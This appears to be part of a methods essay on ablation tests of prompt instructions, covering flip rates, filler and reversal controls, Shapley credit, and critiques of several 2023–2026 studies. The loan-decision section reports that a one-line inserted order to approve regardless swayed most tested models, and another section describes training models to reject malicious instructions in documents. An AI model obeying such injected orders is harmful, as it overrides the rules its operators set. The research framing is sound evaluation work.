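A flip rate measures influence, meaning whether part of an instruction changes the output. An instruction can have influence without compliance, or compliance without influence, as four possible results from the office manager's and the puzzle's instructions illustrate:

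| | Removing the instruction changes the output | Removing it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Output complies** | The summary has 190 words with the 200-word limit and 400 without it | The summary is calm with or without the request |
| **Output does not comply** | The summary has 260 words with the limit and 400 without it | The puzzle answer is 1 with or without the instruction to give a smaller number |

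The career-reflection agent may belong in the last cell because it rarely challenged anyone, with or without an instruction to do so in its prompt. However, nobody ran a controlled ablation on it.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identify, Classify, Act*, measure whether an instruction influences a response separately from whether the response complies with it. They train models to follow useful instructions inside documents and reject malicious ones. They keep a training example only if removing the useful instruction changes the response and removing the malicious one does not. A judge model then decides whether the response follows each instruction. With the number of examples held constant, a stricter test of influence produced safer and more useful models. Examples in which an instruction changes nothing are apparently poor training data, even if the output complies.

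An instruction can also influence the agent without a judge noticing. If removing the manager's request to open each complaint individually makes the agent switch to a script in every run, the flip rate measured from the log is 1, but annotators who see only the summaries may report no change.

### Deletion, filler and reversal

Deleting a sentence also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it, and either change could affect the output. A researcher can avoid this by replacing the sentence with a neutral one of the same length, such as "The board meets on the third floor." Any change in the output is then more likely to come from the content of the deleted sentence, though the filler may have its own effect.

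Reversal replaces the sentence with its opposite, so the manager would ask for a blunt and critical tone. If the model writes calmly by default, deleting the sentence or replacing it with filler will show no effect, but reversal may change every summary. That would show that the model responds to requests about tone, but not that the original request had any effect.

In an early experiment, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people and models comparable prompts (*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*). Each prompt had two sentences with one of four things between them: an instruction to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, an irrelevant remark, an instruction to do a different task (such as saying whether the sentences had many similar words), or nothing. For the different-task condition, the researchers chose sentences for which the two tasks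 had opposite answers, so a "yes" or "no" showed which task the respondent had done.

They collected 597 responses from crowd workers in the United States. Only each person's first item counted as the test, so learning from earlier items couldn't affect the results. The models were T0++, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long superseded.

When an irrelevant remark replaced the instruction, both people and models mostly judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. With one remark, about the history of English grammar, people were right 79% of the time and the models between 67% and 83%. When the instruction was for a different task, people did that task, but T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 often still judged whether one sentence followed from the other. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though not reliably. When the instruction was to judge whether two sentences had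 the same meaning, GPT-4 did the wrong task every time.

Earlier researchers had taken good performance under irrelevant prompts as a sign that models don't read instructions as people do. The human results weaken that argument, because people also find a sensible default task when the instruction is missing. An unchanged output after an instruction is deleted or replaced with filler is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores instructions. A better test is to give a contrary instruction that has a different right answer. Webson and colleagues studied only one default task, which may be unusually easy to guess from two sentences and a yes-or-no choice.

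### Removing one sentence from a long description

Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, tried both filler and reversal on a much longer text. For each of 14 historical figures, Gulaya used half of the person's autobiography to generate a "Behavioral Specification", a document of about 5,000 words that describes how that person reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 then used the document to predict how the person had responded to situations in the other half, and five model judges rated each prediction from 1 to 5 against what the person had written. The whole document raised the average rating by 0.89 points for the nine people the model knew least about, while another person's document helped much less.

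For the ablation, Gulaya took 16 predictions that were much better with the document than without it. For each, a program found the sentence that shared the most words with the question and the relevant passage, and Gulaya replaced that sentence with neutral filler or with its opposite. The filler lowered the rating by only 0.05 points on average, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.45 to a gain of 0.35. Gulaya suggests that other sentences in the document convey the same pattern when one is missing.

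That is plausible, but the design can't establish it. The 16 predictions were selected because their ratings had risen so much, and exceptional ratings are usually partly due to luck. When Gulaya reran them with the document unchanged, the average rating fell by 1.44 points, even at a setting meant to make outputs repeatable. Much of the improvement had therefore disappeared before anyone removed a sentence. The interval also includes a loss of 0.45 points, which is half the benefit of the entire document for the nine less familiar people. Counting shared words may also have identified the wrong sentence.

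The reversal result is even stranger. Gulaya reports the original rating minus the rating after reversal as −0.24, with an interval from −0.45 to −0.02. This would mean that the predictions improved when a sentence about the person stated the opposite of the truth. Redundancy can't explain that, but the minus sign may be a mistake, or the same unstable ratings may have produced the result.

### Why removing one part at a time misses redundancy

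Suppose that the manager's request contains both "use a calm tone" and "write nothing that would alarm the board", and that either sentence is enough to make every summary calm. Let *v* be the share of summaries that are calm:

| Sentences in the request | *v* |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "Calm tone" only | 1 |
| "Alarm" only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

Removing either sentence alone from the full request leaves *v* at 1, so each appears to have no effect in a one-at-a-time ablation, even though removing both would reduce *v* to 0.

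The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, avoids this mistake. Each part's credit is its average gain when the parts are added one by one in every possible order. "Calm tone" raises *v* from 0 to 1 in the half of the orders where it comes first and adds nothing when it comes second, so its credit is one half. The other sentence gets the same credit.

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), which measures how adjectives in a prompt affect a model's accuracy, gives the general formula. For part *i* out of *M* parts:

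φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other parts, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before *i*. For "calm tone", the formula gives ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½.

The credits always add up to the effect of all the parts together, which is 1 here, but they don't show how the parts combine. If a calm summary required both sentences, *v* would be 1 for the full request and 0 for every other row, and each sentence would again get a half. The manager could safely delete one sentence if the two were redundant but not if both were required, so she would need the table of subsets as well as the credits.

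*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) runs a prompt with all 16 subsets of four fields and computes a related measure, the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset of the other parts equal weight. If any one of three sentences were enough to make a summary calm, each would get a Banzhaf value of a quarter, because it makes a difference only when both of the others are absent. These values add up to three quarters, whereas the Shapley values would be a third each and add up to 1.

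### Estimating the credits by sampling

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires results for every subset of the parts. That means 32 subsets for five parts, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for 20, with several outputs for each. Researchers can estimate the value with less computation by adding the parts in random orders. For each order, they start with none of the parts, add one at a time, sample an output at every step and record whether it complies. The average change in compliance when a part is added, taken across the orders, estimates that part's Shapley value. *SkillShapley* (2026), which assigns credit to the steps in an agent's skill instructions, cites work on such sampling from as early as 2009.

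With 20 parts, 100 random orders require 100 × 21 = 2,100 outputs. If each output either complies or doesn't, the standard error of each part's credit is at most 0.1, and halving it requires four times as many orders. A hundred orders are enough to find one dominant instruction among 20, but not to rank the minor ones.

Sampling subsets directly can assign credit wrongly when some subsets go untried. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) describes an agent that attempts each problem with no rules, with all of its rules and with random selections of them. The credits are exact if the agent tries every subset, but otherwise the method counts the reward for an untried subset as zero. If nobody tried "alarm" on its own in the manager's example, "calm tone" would get all the credit and "alarm" none, even though the two sentences are equally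 useful. Averaging over many problems should even out some of these errors, but the credits for a single problem could be badly wrong.

*llmSHAP* (2025) points out that the mathematical guarantees behind the Shapley value assume each subset has one fixed result, while a language model can give different outputs for the same subset. Two equally useful sentences may therefore get different credit by chance, and only more samples can correct that.

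*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) ran all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent, so it could calculate Shapley values without estimating them. Three components were instructions telling the agent to plan, reason in steps and review its own work. The other two were access to tools and a working memory. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, tools had a Shapley value of +0.177 and the planning instruction had one of −0.029, where scores run from 0 to 1. The planning instruction therefore made the agent slightly worse on average.

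Liu also repeated selected combinations ten times, and the results show how one component can change another's effect:

| Components | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tools | 0.233 |
| Tools and review | 0.193 |
| Tools and step-by-step reasoning | 0.215 |
| Tools, step-by-step reasoning and review | 0.220 |
| All five | 0.177 |

The review instruction lowered the score by 0.040 when the agent had only tools, but made almost no difference when the agent was also instructed to reason in steps. Testing it in only one of these settings would therefore have led to a wrong conclusion about the other. Still, adding up a fixed effect for each component explained 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations, so interactions were small compared with the effect of tools.

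The effects also depended on the task and the model. The review instruction helped Llama 3.1 8B with arithmetic problems and Llama 3.1 70B with HotpotQA. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations Liu tested scored almost the same. Liu measured correct answers rather than compliance, but a flip rate measured on one model may similarly not hold for its successor.

### Removing the rules against emotional appeals

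In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway models that apply fixed rules. Eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, decided loan applications, grade appeals and the priority of emergency patients. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680. The prompt also includes either the applicant's account of hardship or a neutral passage of about the same length, such as one about a botanical garden. The models should refuse the loan in both versions, and a program can read the decision from a fixed field, so the study needs no judge.

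Some of the rules also said that personal stories were inadmissible. The researchers removed these statements to test whether they mattered. They also varied whether the story appeared in a separate block or among the facts of the case. The table shows how many percentage points higher the approval rate was with an emotional story than with a neutral passage.

| Rules against stories | Place of the story | Approval gap | 95% interval |
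|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Separate block | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.6 |
| Kept | Among the facts | +1.1 | −2.5 to +4.8 |
| Removed | Separate block | −0.3 | −3.8 to +3.1 |
| Removed | Among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |

The average gap between emotional and neutral cases was 1.05 points without the rules and 0.15 with them, which gives the reported effect of +0.9. This effect doesn't measure the decisions themselves, so it would not show whether removing the rules made the models approve more applications of both kinds.

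The results also don't establish that the effect is negligible. Chun and Elkins had decided that a gap within three points either way would be too small to matter. All four estimates fall within that range, but their intervals all extend beyond it. If the four results are independent, the intervals imply that removing the rules could have changed the gap by anywhere from about −2.6 to +4.4 points.

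Redundancy is a concern here too, because each experiment may have removed one safeguard while leaving the other in place. In the version that kept the rules and the separate block, the prompt also labelled the story inadmissible and told the model to ignore it. In another experiment, the researchers removed that label and instruction but kept the rules, and they found similarly small gaps. The version with no rules and the story among the facts comes closest to removing both safeguards. It has the largest gap, but even that gap is not statistically significant.

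The most likely explanation is that the rules against stories were unnecessary. Every version still told the models to require a credit score of 680, and a model that applies this requirement will refuse the applicant whatever else it reads. The study's controls support this explanation because they show that the models did respond to other changes in the prompt, which makes the stories' lack of effect more informative. When the researchers changed the deciding fact, the models gave the right new decision 82% of the time. When they inserted a one-line order to approve regardless, seven of the eight models approved.

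Chun and Elkins also report flip rates, which show why researchers must pair decisions from the same case. In the main experiment, the emotional and neutral decisions differed in 2.9% of matched pairs, with about as many changes in each direction. In a smaller test with more persuasive stories, the flip rate was 43%, although the approval rates differed by only 0.6 points. A third of the cases called for the favourable decision, so pairing decisions from different cases at random would give a flip rate of 2 × ⅓ × ⅔ = 44%. The 43% is therefore more likely to come from mismatched pairs than from erratic decisions by the models.

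### Removing an instruction that competes with the limit

Removing part of an instruction can also improve compliance with the rest. Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, asked nine models to explain concepts such as recursion and impressionism in exactly 35 words. The prompts ranged from about two to 135 words, and compliance was worst at around 27. When Baxi removed phrases that encouraged "comprehensive", "detailed" and "helpful" answers from prompts of that length, compliance improved in 71 of 72 trials, by an average of 598%.

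The direction of the effect is plausible, because a request for a comprehensive answer conflicts with a 35-word limit, but its size is doubtful. The percentage is large mainly because the starting scores were very low, between 0.08 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the average in the main results was 6.54 out of 10 for prompts of the same length. The two parts of the study also list different models, with only o3, GPT-5 and o4-mini clearly in both, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

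The scores after the ablation are also questionable. Baxi had three model judges score the word count, although a few lines of code could check it. As an example of success, the study prints a 24-word answer from GPT-5 to an instruction that asked for exactly 35 words, and calls its compliance near-perfect. Under the study's own scoring guide, an answer that misses the target by 11 words should get 4 or 5 out of 10, yet GPT-5's average after the ablation is a perfect 1.00. The judges may have treated "exactly 35 words" as a maximum. Their agreement on compliance in the main experiment was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.90, so they may share the same mistake.

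Baxi calls the experiment an "RLHF ablation", after the training method that uses human ratings to make models more helpful, and concludes that this training is the dominant cause of the violations. But the experiment removed words from a prompt without changing the models' training. Removing words also shortened the prompt, and the study's main finding is that prompt length affects compliance. Replacing the deleted words with neutral phrases of the same length would show how much of the improvement came from removing the request for detail.

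### Removing the judge's instructions

Model judges follow instructions too, usually a rubric that lists the criteria for the verdict. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) tested how much these instructions contribute and found that highly detailed ones helped judges only a little. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model and involves no instructions, sometimes matched human ratings better, especially for writing quality.

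A judge may already know what fluent writing looks like, but needs the instructions to assess compliance, because nobody can guess from a summary that its writer had a limit of 200 words. Consistent with this, *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that criteria people wrote for the particular request helped judges tell good responses from bad ones more than general criteria or no criteria did.

Criteria written by a model can make a judge less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites an experiment in which carelessly generated criteria lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test for model judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%. The survey attributes such failures to the fact that generated rubrics tend to focus on length and format and neglect requirements that the request only implies. Removing the criteria in such a rubric one at a time might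 not reveal that the judge would do better without any of them.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the opposite ablation, removing the response and keeping the rubric. A simple predictor did better than chance at predicting the judges' verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. This could mean that the wording of a criterion influences the judge. The paper recommends testing for that but doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect.

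However, a perfectly accurate judge could produce the same result, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. If 90% of summaries keep to the word limit but only 30% leave out the customers' names, anyone who knows which criterion is under test can guess most of the verdicts without reading a summary. A researcher could separate the two explanations by keeping the responses fixed and rewording each criterion without changing its meaning. An accurate judge would give the same verdicts, apart from the variation seen when it judges the same wording twice.
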